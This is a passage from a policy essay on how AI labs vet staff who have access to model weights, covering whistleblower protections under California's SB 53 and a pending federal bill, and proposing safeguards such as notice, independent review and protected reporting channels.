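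Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the same institute, wrote that no law he knew of protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that probably none should. He had no firm opinion on whether the dismissals were right. The three researchers also raised concerns inside OpenAI, and SB 53 can protect internal reports. To win under that law, they would have to show that the report concerned a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and contributed to their dismissal. A general worry about models that are harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

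The institute also warned that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report that reveals no violation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI violated a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The suit shows that he can respond to an attack after it happens, but acting on an employee's warning beforehand would be harder.

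No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, though the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover contractors and former employees. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, so an employee could warn about poor insider controls without identifying a legal violation.

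A House draft from June 2026 would add whistleblower protections but override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the Frontier Act in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A federal override could remove some of California's protections, depending on its wording.

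### Safeguards for screened staff

Consent is a weak safeguard when refusing a check means losing one's job, as the scientists in Pasadena found. Clear notice is more useful. A lab can tell staff which systems it monitors, what leads to a closer inquiry, and what they may discuss with outsiders. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Honest employees can see from such a list what they may not share, and it is of little help to a spy.

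Limits on how a lab uses and keeps this information are harder to set. California's general privacy law, which has fully covered employees since 2023, requires large companies to tell staff what they collect, why, and how long they will keep it. A lab could bar managers from using vetting files in decisions about pay, promotion or research policy. Deleting everything after a year would be a mistake, because at Google a one-year limit would have erased about the first seven months of evidence against Linwei Ding. A lab should keep its records of access to sensitive files for several years, and quickly delete private information, such as a debt the employee has explained, once a reviewer has cleared it.

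Investigators should not report to a manager whom the employee under investigation has criticised. For most staff, it would be enough to use a separate security team that tells managers only whether the employee may keep their access. For a prominent critic, an outside lawyer who answers to the board would be more credible. If investigators need a researcher's help to judge whether a document reveals anything valuable, that researcher should come from another team.

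People who lose a US security clearance normally receive written reasons and can appeal, although the government may withhold classified details. The OpenAI researchers say they received nothing in writing. A lab could suspend a suspect's access immediately, keep paying them, and let an independent reviewer see all the evidence before any dismissal. If the review took a month, a lab that suspended three researchers would lose three researcher-months of work, a smaller loss than wrongly dismissing them or letting a leak continue.

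A protected channel for safety concerns would do the most to separate whistleblowers from leakers, because employees who can report a danger safely have less reason to contact outsiders secretly. The main technical problem is keeping reports anonymous. A lab that logs messages and file access to catch insiders can often work out who wrote a report, so the channel should run outside the lab's network. The recipient must also be able to understand the reports and keep secrets. The Institute for Law & AI says the attorney general's office needs specialised expertise for this. Employees could tell an outside expert about a dangerous model design without making it public, but the expert would need vetting too.

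### How much scrutiny custody justifies

Supporters of intrusive vetting can reply that nobody has to work with a frontier model's weights. People who choose to, often for very high pay, take charge of something that could badly hurt strangers who never agreed to the risk. A few questions about debts and foreign contacts are mild compared with the yearly medical reviews and random drug tests for people who handle nuclear weapons.

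This is a good argument for examining people who can export weights or change a major training run, but a much weaker one for examining a researcher who runs small experiments on public data. A lab that lets nearly everyone read its secrets could claim that everyone is a custodian, but it created that situation and could change it by compartmentalising access. The argument also covers only conduct that affects the asset, such as hidden payments or unexplained copying. Over the summer, Wang signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. Her opinion is not evidence of whether she would leak a secret, so a lab should not count it against her.

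The nuclear comparison also supports stronger rights for staff. Nuclear workers who lose their certification under the Human Reliability Program can ask for a hearing, and since 1978 federal law has protected nuclear industry employees who report safety violations. Staff at AI labs have agreed to some of the same scrutiny without equivalent federal protection. If a model is dangerous enough to justify reading a researcher's private messages, the researcher should also be able to warn the government about it. That right doesn't extend to publishing the model's design, which could help the people the vetting is meant to stop.
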